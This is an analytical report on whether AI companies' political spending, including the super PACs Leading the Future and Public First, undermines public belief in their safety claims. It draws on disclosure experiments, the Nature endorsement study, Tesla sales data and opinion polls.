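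The ad hurt Erickson badly in every version. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. The ad hurt him least when Cook signed it, and he kept about as many votes when the notice listed the millionaire donors. The usual legal notice made no detectable difference compared with no notice, and the admission of secrecy made little difference.

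Dowling and colleagues conclude that listing top donors is a viable way to reduce the power of group ads. Their own tests support this only in part. Erickson's vote was significantly higher with the donor list than with the admission of secrecy, but not significantly higher than with the usual notice, which is the comparison that matters for changing the law. Each of the seven versions had only about 290 viewers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The result on secrecy also differs from that of the Missouri experiment, in which news of secrecy did the most damage. A whole article about hidden donors is presumably harder to overlook than half a sentence at the end of an ad.

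### Reassuring names

In 2010 the utility Pacific Gas & Electric supplied $46.4 million of the $46.5 million behind California's Proposition 16, which would have made it harder for local governments to go into the electricity business. The company campaigned under the name Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote. Scholars call such a group a veiled political actor, and *Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie, 2020) tested how well this kind of concealment works.

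Lesenyie first measured how knowledgeable and trustworthy people found real campaign names and the real interest groups behind them. Then, in six ads about ballot measures, Lesenyie varied whether viewers saw no sponsor, only the campaign's name, or the major donor too. Compared with no sponsor, the campaign name made no difference in three of the six cases and lowered support in others. When viewers saw the donor, their support mostly depended on the donor's credibility, and a donor they did not believe produced a backlash. Hiding the donor therefore most helps donors whom people would otherwise reject. In two cases opinion may already have been as favourable as it could get, which would hide any effect.

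*Reading the Fine Print?* (Lesenyie 2016), an earlier policy brief, put the result more strongly. It said that the common form of disclosure, "without exception", lets unknown groups persuade as effectively as familiar, credible ones, and it gave "Citizens for Safety" as a name that can deceive. The published article is more careful and deserves more weight. The brief also reported that people remembered the sponsor no better when the notice came in the first five seconds of an ad than when it came in the last five.

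American Mission, Leading the Future and Public First are veiled names in this sense. But on Lesenyie's results, exposure would hurt an AI donor whom viewers already distrust and might help one they consider knowledgeable and honest. Viewers are unlikely to think AI companies ignorant of AI, so any distrust would be about their honesty.

A reassuring name is also no guarantee of winning. Proposition 16 failed, with 47% in favour.

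Most of these experiments show people a single ad, while voters in a real campaign hear both sides. Lesenyie's 2024 experiment added an opposing message for some of its 327 California undergraduates, who read a newspaper editorial against the ad's position before watching the ad. Some versions of the ad also named a credible donor. The editorial changed opinion on all three ballot measures. Naming the donor had small and inconsistent effects, even though Lesenyie had chosen donors using a separate group's ratings of their trustworthiness and expertise. The students were far from typical voters (217 Democrats and 23 Republicans), but the finding about competing messages probably applies more widely. In a race where two AI networks advertise against each other and reporters cover both, a small-print donor disclosure should matter less than it does in a laboratory.

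### Candidates who refuse the money

A second group of experiments varies the candidate's funding without showing an ad. Here "PAC money" means direct contributions to candidates from ordinary political action committees.

Dudley and Neff (2025), in *The Cost of Political Action Committee Funding*, showed 1,666 Mechanical Turk workers a profile of an invented candidate in a presidential primary. The profile either listed $9,446,128 from PACs or stated that the candidate had refused PAC funds. A photograph showed a Black or White man or woman. Respondents rated their agreement with six statements about the candidate, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

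Refusing the money improved all six ratings, though mostly by small amounts. Respondents thought the candidate more ethical, less corrupt and more likely to work for people like them. They also thought the candidate more likely to win, although Dudley and Neff had expected PAC money to look like a sign of strength. Only one rating changed direction, with respondents thinking that funded candidates cared more about donors than voters and that candidates who refused the money did not. On average, respondents rated even the funded candidates as ethical and not corrupt. The White woman gained most from refusing, and none of the Black woman's six ratings changed significantly.

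*Do candidates benefit from rejecting PAC contributions?* reports an experiment in a large national survey in 2020, which also found that voters prefer candidates who turn down PAC money. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

Refusing donations works like burning money in economic theory, since the candidate gives up something useful and voters take that as a sign of loyalty. Candidates cannot send this signal about AI super PACs, because they can denounce the groups' ads but have no donation to refuse. Respondents in the refusal experiments also judged the recipient of the money, whereas the question about safety claims concerns the giver. The most useful finding is that respondents suspected funded candidates of serving donors but still called them ethical. People who hear that an AI company funds campaigns may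 similarly conclude that it wants something from Congress without concluding that it lies about its products.

### Persuading voters and being believed

These experiments measure whether people support a candidate or a ballot measure, not whether they believe the donor about anything else. Weber and colleagues asked how credible the sponsor was, as did Dowling and colleagues, but in both studies the sponsor was an invented group whose ad viewers had seen minutes earlier. Dowling and colleagues left those answers out of their manuscript for lack of space. They report that viewers liked the invented group, USA Forward, least when they saw its donors, though the difference from the usual notice was not significant.

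The safety claims also differ from the ads because the audience already knows who is making them. An ad by an unknown group benefits from hiding its source, and disclosure removes that benefit. Anthropic's warnings and OpenAI's assurances appear under the companies' own names, so disclosure has no such effect on them. News of political spending can change belief in these statements only by changing what people think of the company's motives. This is less direct than discounting an ad because of who paid for it.

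The invented groups in the experiments had no reputation to lose. A real company has one, so the damage could be larger. But people who already have an opinion of a company are also harder to influence, as were the undergraduates who had read an editorial. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

The results apply best to issue ads. When Build American AI campaigns for a single national AI law, it makes a policy claim under a name that reveals little about its funders, much as Pacific Gas & Electric did. Public First Action's educational work, which Anthropic helps to fund, is similar. Lesenyie's findings suggest that viewers would judge both groups partly by their donors if a notice named those donors, and would often believe the groups' claims if there were no notice.

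No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have named an AI company as the donor. The Institute for Family Studies tested which messages about AI are compelling to American voters, using quotations from prominent people with strong views, but it removed the speakers' names to avoid bias. That was sensible for comparing arguments, but it means the test cannot show whether knowing who is speaking makes people believe a message less.

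### An experiment on safety claims

A direct test would need at least four randomly assigned groups. Half the participants would read a real safety claim by an AI company and half would not. Within each half, some would learn about the company's political spending, and the rest would read an equally long, neutral item about the company. Everyone would then rate how likely the claim is to be true.

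The company's credibility is the difference in belief between people who read its claim and people who did not. The damage from the spending is how much that difference shrinks among people who know about the money. An experiment without groups that never see the claim could not distinguish a loss of credibility from a general change in attitudes toward AI.

Testing whether knowing about the spending weakens the effect of a safety claim takes many more participants than the studies above had. Suppose people rate their belief in the claim from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, and that reading it raises belief by 10 points, or by only 5 among people who know about the spending. The experiment must then detect a loss of 5 points. With *n* people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the estimated loss is 50/√*n*. An 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance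 level requires a standard error of about 5 ÷ 2.8, or 1.8, and therefore 784 people per group.

| What the experiment should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| The claim raises belief by 10 points | about 200 |
| Knowing about the spending cuts that rise by 5 points | about 3,100 |
| The cut differs by 5 points between Republicans and Democrats | about 12,500 |

The partisan question needs the most participants because it compares two losses, each of which is a difference between differences. Testing warnings, assurances and policy claims on separate participants would triple every sample size.

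The details of the spending should also vary at random. Participants could read that the company paid, that its president paid personally, or that an outside investor did. The money could go to Democrats, Republicans or both, and support stricter or lighter rules. With real companies, researchers can vary only which true facts people read, so they could not truthfully say that OpenAI gave corporate money to Leading the Future. An invented company would allow every combination, but it would have no reputation to lose. The best design would probably use real companies for the main test and an invented one for combinations that do not exist.

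Researchers would also want to ask about trust in the company separately from belief in the claim. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has suitable questions, such as whether people trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", with "no" scored as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. That question covers AI developers as a class, so it would need rewording for a single company. Some participants should read about the money in a news story and others in a plain list of donors, since only the list worked in the Missouri experiment.

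## Evidence on what taking sides does to credibility

A closer test than the advertising experiments would be to tell some people that a well-known source has taken a political side and see whether they still trust it. The best such test concerns the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020.

### Nature's endorsement

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans through an online panel in the summer of 2021. A random half read a summary of *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden, in which the journal criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic and said it expected Biden to do better. The other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* is one of the most prestigious journals in the world. Zhang analysed the 3,885 people who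 preferred either Biden or Trump.

The table shows how reading about the endorsement changed the answers. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary across the whole sample. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63* | +0.05 |
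| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16* | +0.02 |
| Biden would have handled COVID-19 better in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The fall of 0.85 among Trump supporters is more than twice the gap between them and Biden supporters without the endorsement (0.39). An endorsement is hardly evidence of how much a journal knows, yet Trump supporters lowered their rating of how informed *Nature* is more than their rating of how unbiased it is. Zhang's result suggests that political money could damage an AI company's reputation for expertise as well as for honesty.

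Zhang also measured behaviour. The Delta variant was spreading, and participants could ask for easy-to-read articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. They could choose *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic, news websites, any combination of these, or nothing. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 22.9% of those who had. This is harder to dismiss than a survey answer, because people were passing up information relevant to their own health. But some of them may have read the Mayo Clinic's article and ended up just as well informed.

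*Nature* gained very little from the endorsement. Biden supporters trusted the journal slightly more, but Zhang detected no change in either camp's view of the candidates, even on the pandemic and science, the subjects the endorsement stressed.

Before the experiment, Zhang asked people how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, trust fell two to three times as much in those who thought it not at all likely as in those who were sure it had. People who update on new information should react this way. The result suggests that companies would lose less trust than journals by getting involved in elections, because many people already assume that large companies try to influence politicians, while few expect a scientific journal to take sides.

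### Trust in the speaker, belief in the statement

One part of the experiment comes close to testing whether people would still believe a safety claim. Zhang showed everyone a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that climate change is real and caused by humans. The endorsement group also saw a reminder that *Nature* had backed Biden. Trump supporters in that group were about as likely to accept the statement as those in the other group. The margins of error allow for a drop in acceptance of at most about 0.16 standard deviations, a fraction of the drop in trust.

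Zhang's experiment doesn't show that belief in warnings survives a loss of trust, because everyone saw the climate statement, which leaves no way to measure its effect. If the statement changed no minds in either group, there was no persuasive effect for the endorsement to weaken. Most Americans had also settled their views on climate change long before, with the parties far apart. Most people who hear a warning about what a new AI model can do have no opinion about it and little besides the speaker to judge it by. I expect trust to matter more for those warnings, though Zhang's data can't confirm it.

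### What the reviewers objected to

*Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the study, released the reviewers' reports as *Peer Review Information*. One reviewer called the study one of the two or three most important articles on science communication in the previous five years. The other thought Zhang had overstated the conclusion. That reviewer wrote that the experiment showed an endorsement can reduce trust, but not that this one did so in 2020 or that others will. Participants read about the endorsement because Zhang showed it to them, about nine months after *Nature* published it.

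The same reviewer objected to Zhang's suggestion that the effects would last, because the experiment measured them only once, within minutes. Zhang deleted the suggestion and called for follow-up surveys. Zhang also narrowed the claims from scientific organisations to scientific journals, which is a reason to be cautious about applying them to companies.

Zhang's main finding, that *Nature*'s political endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal, has held up so far. Zhang had seen similar effects in a smaller pilot in May 2021. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, recomputed the results and tried other methods. They confirmed the main finding but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists generally had fallen. Because they used Zhang's data, their work cannot show whether a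 new group of people would react the same way.

If the spillover to other scientists is small, one AI company's politics may not do much harm to the warnings of companies that stay out of elections. Zhang thought the spillover might depend on *Nature*'s fame, which leads people to see the journal as representing science as a whole. People may see OpenAI as representing AI in a similar way.

### Backing a policy

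Scientists who argue for a policy seem to lose much less credibility. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* describes an experiment that John Kotcher led at George Mason University in 2014. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. In some versions he only described new evidence or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others he called for action in general, for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, or for more nuclear power plants.

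Participants in the experiment found Wilson about as credible when he called for action, or for cuts at coal plants, as when he described the evidence. His credibility fell only when he argued for nuclear power. The co-author who wrote the article takes this as a warning about promoting specific, unpopular policies. Participants rated all of his posts as more scientific than political, and the experiment did not include a partisan post.

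Zhang reconciles the two experiments with a scale of advocacy proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner. The scale runs from statements that involve little value judgement to recommendations of political tactics, and the risk to a speaker's credibility rises along it. Supporting a policy falls in the middle, and telling people whom to vote for is near the top. Hyde's 2026 review, *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, concludes more broadly that political involvement by scientific institutions substantially reduces trust in them. That conclusion seems too broad if it covers posts like Wilson's.

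On this reading, an AI company that publicly supports a transparency law is in Wilson's position, and one that pays for ads urging people to elect a candidate is in *Nature*'s. Anthropic has tried to stay in Wilson's position by barring Public First Action from using its gifts in elections, but this can work only with people who know about the restriction.

### When the policy itself belongs to a party

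Policy and party are harder to separate than Donner's scale implies. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed 1,704 Americans five profiles of invented scientists, each with a Twitter biography and a real tweet. The profiles ranged from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, with a neutral one in the middle. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10.

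| Scientist's profile | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The figures compare each scientist with the neutral one. A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same overall results. As with *Nature*, scientists lost far more credibility among opponents than they gained among allies. Democrats marked down scientists from the other side more than Republicans did, so a company that sides with Republicans may lose more credibility than one that sides with Democrats. Participants rated five profiles in a row that differed most noticeably in politics, which probably made them pay more attention to politics than they would when reading the news.

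In *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, Altenmüller and colleagues (2024) propose that people's trust in scientists depends on how closely they think the scientists' politics match their own. This fits the pattern in the table. Under this explanation, a speaker can also lose trust without doing anything political, when listeners come to associate the whole profession with one party.

Another task in the Alabrese experiment tried to separate research on a political topic from the researcher's own politics. Each respondent saw the profile of one economist, who posted either about uncontroversial theory or about research showing that certain policies harm migrants' health. Some of the migration profiles also hinted at the economist's politics by including "advocate for equality" or "proud patriot" in the biography.

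Republicans found the economist 12% less credible when the research was about migration. The left-leaning biography lowered their rating by another 5%, and the right-leaning one raised it by 5%. Democrats found the economist 8.6% more credible when the research was about migration, but the right-leaning biography cancelled that gain. So the topic mattered more to Republicans than the hint about the economist's politics, though a clear party label might have had a stronger effect than a phrase in a biography.

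This helps to explain why advocacy did so little damage to Wilson's credibility. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did whether or not he advocated anything. He was a climate scientist, and he may already have lost their trust because of his topic, before he asked for any policy. The economist started from a neutral topic and had more trust to lose.

Election spending could make AI safety one party's cause if the public came to link safeguards with one party and light rules with the other. Safety warnings would then lose half their audience, even when they came from a company that had never given money to anyone. If both parties contain supporters of each position, as the networks' spending so far suggests, a company can probably keep arguing for a law without losing much credibility.

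### Tesla after Elon Musk's political turn

People in these experiments had nothing to lose by giving a stranger a lower rating. Tesla, the electric car maker, offers evidence on what customers do when the head of a company takes a side. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022, gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then ran the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%.

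Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared monthly new Tesla registrations in more and less Democratic counties from March 2020 to April 2025. Sales had already been growing faster in Democratic counties, so they could not simply attribute the difference after October 2022 to Musk. They used two methods to account for the earlier trend.

The first method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Before October 2022, monthly Tesla registrations per 10,000 vehicles grew by 0.15 more each month in a hypothetical all-Democratic county than in an all-Republican one. Afterwards, the difference shrank by 0.05 each month. Gillingham and colleagues attribute this change in trend, about 0.2 a month, to Musk. Registrations of other electric and hybrid cars gained almost exactly as much, which suggests that nearly every lost Tesla buyer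 chose one of those instead.

The second method compares Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. Before October 2022, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' preference for Teslas over those rivals was fairly steady, so Gillingham and colleagues attribute the later change to Musk. They halve the result because each buyer who switches from a Tesla to a rival counts twice, as one fewer Tesla sale and one more rival sale.

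A Yale study estimates that Musk's politics lost Tesla 1.02 million US sales by one method and 1.26 million by another, equal to 67% and 83% of the cars it sold in the period. Industry analysts doubted figures that large, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Axios noted that Tesla's best US year was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars, while the estimates imply that it would have sold more than a million a year without Musk's politics. Gillingham, a co-author, replied that Tesla could have produced that many.

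The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Both methods assume that after October 2022 nothing else turned buyers away from Tesla more in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. Other carmakers were releasing new electric models at the time, and if these appealed most to buyers in Democratic areas, competition caused some of the loss.

Gillingham and colleagues also assume that Musk had no effect on Republican buyers. In a YouGov survey they use to check this, 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not have or want a Tesla. Among Republican voters, 3% said he was a reason to have or want one and 7% said he was a reason not to. Allowing for such responses changes the estimated loss by less than a tenth. Musk therefore did not attract enough new buyers to make up for those he drove away, much as *Nature* gained little from Biden supporters.

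### A lost sale is not a lost belief

A Democrat who buys another brand of electric car to avoid enriching Musk may still believe everything Tesla says about crash safety. Refusing to buy a Tesla keeps money from Musk and spares the buyer from being seen in one. Neither motive is a reason to reject a company's safety warning, since believing it gives the company no money and isn't visible to other people.

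The switch to other electric and hybrid cars supports the same conclusion. Those buyers turned against a supplier, but most evidently still wanted a cleaner car. Someone who drops ChatGPT for a competitor over politics could likewise still think OpenAI is right about the dangers of AI. Equally, a business may keep paying for Claude because it writes good code and ignore every warning Anthropic issues, so strong revenue wouldn't show that people still believed a company's safety claims after its political spending.

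The Tesla study adds evidence that the hostility is real. People sometimes tell pollsters that they distrust the other side's institutions only to show support for their own, but giving up a car they would otherwise have bought is a more serious step. Zhang's experiment is better evidence on how people treat information, because it measured the damage to whom they trusted and what they chose to read.

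### Funding both parties, or letting an executive fund one

None of these studies tested a source that supported both parties, as both AI networks do. A crude calculation from Zhang's ratings of how informed *Nature* seemed shows why balance may not protect a company. Suppose that listeners divide evenly between the parties, that they react to each gift separately, and that Democrats react to a Republican gift as Trump supporters did to *Nature*'s endorsement. A company that funds one party loses 0.85 among that party's opponents and gains 0.11 among its supporters, an average loss of 0.37. A company that funds both loses about 0.75 with everyone, which closes the partisan gap but doubles the average loss.

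Listeners might instead treat the second gift as cancelling the first. They would then see the company as buying access to whoever wins. That view is unflattering but familiar, and the experiments on candidates who take PAC money suggest that it damages credibility only modestly. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these cases. Giving to both parties should do more to prevent a partisan gap in trust than to preserve trust overall, and only among people who hear about both gifts.

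Most people don't hear about a company's political gifts. If one Republican in ten learned of a company's gift to Democrats and reacted as strongly as Zhang's participants did, average trust among Republicans would fall by less than 0.09 standard deviations. That drop is about as large as the random error in a typical poll's Republican subsample. Ordinary polls could therefore miss a real effect, at least until a gift became widely known.

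Musk's politics became famous, and Tesla's customers held the company responsible for what its chief executive did with his own money and time. But the case is extreme, because Musk was the face of Tesla, gave more than ten times as much as the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, and held a powerful position in the government he had helped elect. Greg Brockman is much less widely known, and Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties.

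An executive's politics should do the most harm to a company's safety claims when the executive also makes those claims. Dario Amodei often warns publicly about the dangers of AI, so a listener who dislikes the campaigns he helped fund has a direct reason to discount his warnings. His gift was far smaller than Brockman's, but it may matter more to how people judge Anthropic's safety claims.

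## What polls say about AI companies and their political money

Zhang measured trust minutes after telling people about an endorsement, whereas pollsters mostly record what people already know and think. In the spring of 2026, few Americans had heard of the AI networks. In an April survey of 2,035 adults for the news site Politico, 9% said they had heard of Leading the Future and 3% had heard of Fairshake, compared with 48% for the NRA and 36% for Planned Parenthood Action Fund, which campaigns for abortion rights. When asked who was spending the most on the midterms, the largest share (29%) wrongly chose oil and gas interests, according to Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms*.

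Public First, the London research company that ran the poll, appears to share only a name with the American network that Anthropic helps to fund. Politico describes the pollster as independent. The interviews took place from April 11 to 14, and the margin of error was 2.2 points, according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms*.

Even if the 9% who had heard of Leading the Future had all trusted AI companies before and then stopped, distrust would have risen by only nine points by April. That limit may be higher now, because the New York primary in June brought heavy news coverage. It may also be too low because people can read that OpenAI's president funds campaigns and forget the super PAC's name.

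### Candidates with AI money behind them

Politico's pollster also asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates backed by different groups. Respondents were "much less likely" to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter ones. The article's text gives no percentages. Both candidates had outside backing, so the answers show a preference for stricter rules rather than a dislike of campaign money. Respondents also knew what each group wanted, which the networks' real ads seldom reveal.

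Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI accountability, asked about the money more directly in October. It surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which all had close Senate races. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). But candidates cannot accept money from a super PAC and have no say in whether one buys ads, so the figure probably overstates how much the spending hurts them. Guardrails Action also has a stake in the result because it belongs to Guardrails Alliance, a PAC that fights AI money in elections.

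Much of the hostility is toward political money in general. In Politico's *Republicans and Democrats agree on 1 big election issue* (2026), 72% of Americans said there was too much money in politics and 5% disagreed. A majority (53%), including 56% of Trump voters, called special interest money a form of corruption that needs stricter rules. Most people would probably think less of a candidate who took money from any industry. Charles Blaettler, the political director of Guardrails Alliance, said its poll found AI super PACs "more toxic" than Wall Street, crypto or AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. That comparison is better evidence of how people see AI money in particular than the three-quarters figure, though a ranking doesn't show how far apart the groups were.

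The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has campaigned against preemption, tested voters' reactions to the policies without mentioning the money. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people, with large samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Each respondent read about one candidate, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican, who wanted either to make AI companies liable for harm to children, to limit state AI laws, or to speed up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

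Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state laws was about neutral among Republican voters nationally, but it hurt candidates among Republican voters in the six states, most of all in Michigan and Louisiana. Toscano and Stone warn against taking what people say about changing their votes literally, though random assignment still makes the comparison between positions fair. On this evidence, a candidate who adopts Leading the Future's main policy risks losing support even if nobody finds out who paid for the ads.

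### OpenAI's partisan gap

Axios and the Harris Poll rank the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America every year. In May 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. Anthropic's gap was one point.

OpenAI's president helped to fund a network that wants light regulation, and OpenAI became more of a Republican favourite. The campaign money could explain this pattern, but so could at least four other things.

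Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and embraced the AI industry, which may have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats. The gap between the parties' ratings also widened for Nvidia, TikTok, Meta and X. Neither Nvidia nor TikTok is known to be a major donor to either network, so something other than the networks' money must have moved their ratings. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that names no sponsor, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's AI policy in September, but 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said the policy should put safety before innovation.

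Anthropic infuriated the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That could have won it support among Democrats and lost it support among Republicans, offsetting the opposite drift that affected other AI companies.

ChatGPT is better known than Claude. If the people who rated Anthropic were mostly people who follow technology, they may have had firmer views of the company and paid less attention to political party.

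Younger Americans lean left and worry more about entry-level jobs. In the Harris survey, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials. Age may therefore explain some of the gap between the parties.

The ranking cannot separate these causes from one another or from campaign money, because the presidency, the technology and the donations all changed between 2024 and 2026. Harris did not report whether respondents knew about any donation. A wider gap also doesn't show which party's opinion changed. OpenAI's gap could reach 12 points because it lost support among Democrats, gained it among Republicans or both, and only the loss would count as damage.

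The Politico poll makes it unlikely that the whole 11-point increase came from people who had heard of Leading the Future. If they made up 9% of each party, their ratings of OpenAI would have had to move apart by 11 ÷ 0.09, or about 122 points, on a scale that ends at 100. Even if 30% of the people who rated OpenAI knew the network, the figure would be 37 points, three times the whole gap. Other political news about OpenAI, such as chief executive Sam Altman's public appearances with Trump, could have reached many more people.

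Political money is a better explanation for X. Its owner, Elon Musk, put more than $445 million into Republican campaigns before the midterms, according to Landymore, and almost everyone knows which party he supports.

The partisan gap in company ratings had not yet become a clear split over AI itself. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. *Trump and AI* found that, in the same week, 52% of likely voters disapproved of Trump's AI policy and 19% approved. Many voters evidently haven't decided which party they associate with AI, so a safety warning could still reach voters in both.

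### Distrust that came before the super PACs

Americans distrusted AI companies well before Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Most of the earlier results in the table come from *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, a list of polls from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation and had reason to pick polls that support it. The October 2026 results come from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) and Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

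| Date | Pollster and sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter rules | 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves |
| September 2024 | YouGov | 72% wanted more regulation of AI, up 15 points in a year |
| April 2025 | Pew Research Center | 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
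| September 2025 | Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 60% distrusted AI somewhat or fully |
| March 2026 | Ipsos | 66% said AI development needed to slow down |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | 64% said AI was developing too fast |
| October 2026 | Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 57% said AI was bad for society, 42% good |

No pollster in the table asked the same question before and after the spending began, so the table cannot show whether distrust rose afterwards. Differences in wording are large enough to hide a change or make one appear where there was none. In April 2026, 44% of Politico's respondents said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's poll six months later. Some of that difference may be a real shift, but the two pollsters may also have offered different answer choices. Pew could partly settle this by repeating its 2025 question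 word for word and asking whether people knew of any AI company's political donations.

The newest polls suggest causes of distrust that have no link to elections. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll opposed building data centers in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of Public Citizen says the companies underestimated how much people despise data centers and AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If Claypool is right, some distrust comes from the companies' own warnings, since people who believe a warning about AI may reasonably trust the company that builds it less.

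Public distrust could also affect how much AI companies spend. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance experts thought the networks had pulled back because the public had soured on AI. Public Citizen argues that the industry is spending on lobbying to win over a public it has alienated. If a company spends because people distrust it, low trust and high spending will occur together even if the spending did not reduce trust.

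Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters also don't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. Toscano and Stone's survey suggests that part of the problem is what some of them say. Respondents read a passage by Marc Andreessen that calls the spread of AI a moral obligation, without knowing who wrote it, and 32% agreed while 31% disagreed. For a passage by Altman about faster scientific progress, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. If a pollster repeated the survey and named the writers to a random half of respondents, any fall in agreement would show how much the writers' reputations reduce support.

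### Federal rules, state rules and the wording of questions

Each network can quote a poll in support of its position on preemption. In Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), 59% of Trump voters and 51% of people who voted for his 2024 Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI. About a quarter of each group preferred to leave them to the states. This result seems to favour Leading the Future.

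Public First can point to a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters by Morning Consult and the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* reports that 57% wanted states to make their own AI rules and 24% wanted to prohibit states from doing so. As Axios describes the choices, states would act "to address local needs and concerns", while a prohibition would spare companies a patchwork of rules. This wording probably added to the 57%, because it makes state rules sound like a benefit to the public and a prohibition sound like a favour to business.

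Even so, polls with other wording find majorities against preemption. In November 2025, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found 57% against and 19% in favour of using a military spending bill to block state AI laws. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%. These answers are compatible with Politico's, because a person can want Washington to take the lead and still object when Congress stops the states from acting. The polls therefore support both Leading the Future's claim that people want national rules and its opponents' claim that people don't want to lose state laws to get them.

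Its other main argument, that a patchwork of state laws would make America lose the race with China, seems less persuasive. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll in which AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI will take their work, paid for the poll in March 2026, and people can want both guardrails and a lead over China. Most polls on AI rules come from sponsors with a position, and few of those sponsors want lighter rules, so the published record probably leans toward regulation. But the majorities are so large that sponsorship is unlikely to explain all of them.

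### Whether distrust builds demand for safety laws

If political spending makes people trust AI companies less, they might want stricter laws. The best evidence comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. It also measured how dangerous people thought AI was and how much they trusted AI companies, the government's handling of AI and the technology itself.

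The table reverses the study's estimates to show what goes with *lower* trust or perceived risk. Each figure compares people who differ by one standard deviation on one measure but are alike on the other measures and on characteristics such as age, income and politics.

| One standard deviation less of | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | +0.14 | −0.05 (not significant) |
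| Trust in government | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Trust in AI technology | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| Perceived risk | −0.49 | −0.59 |

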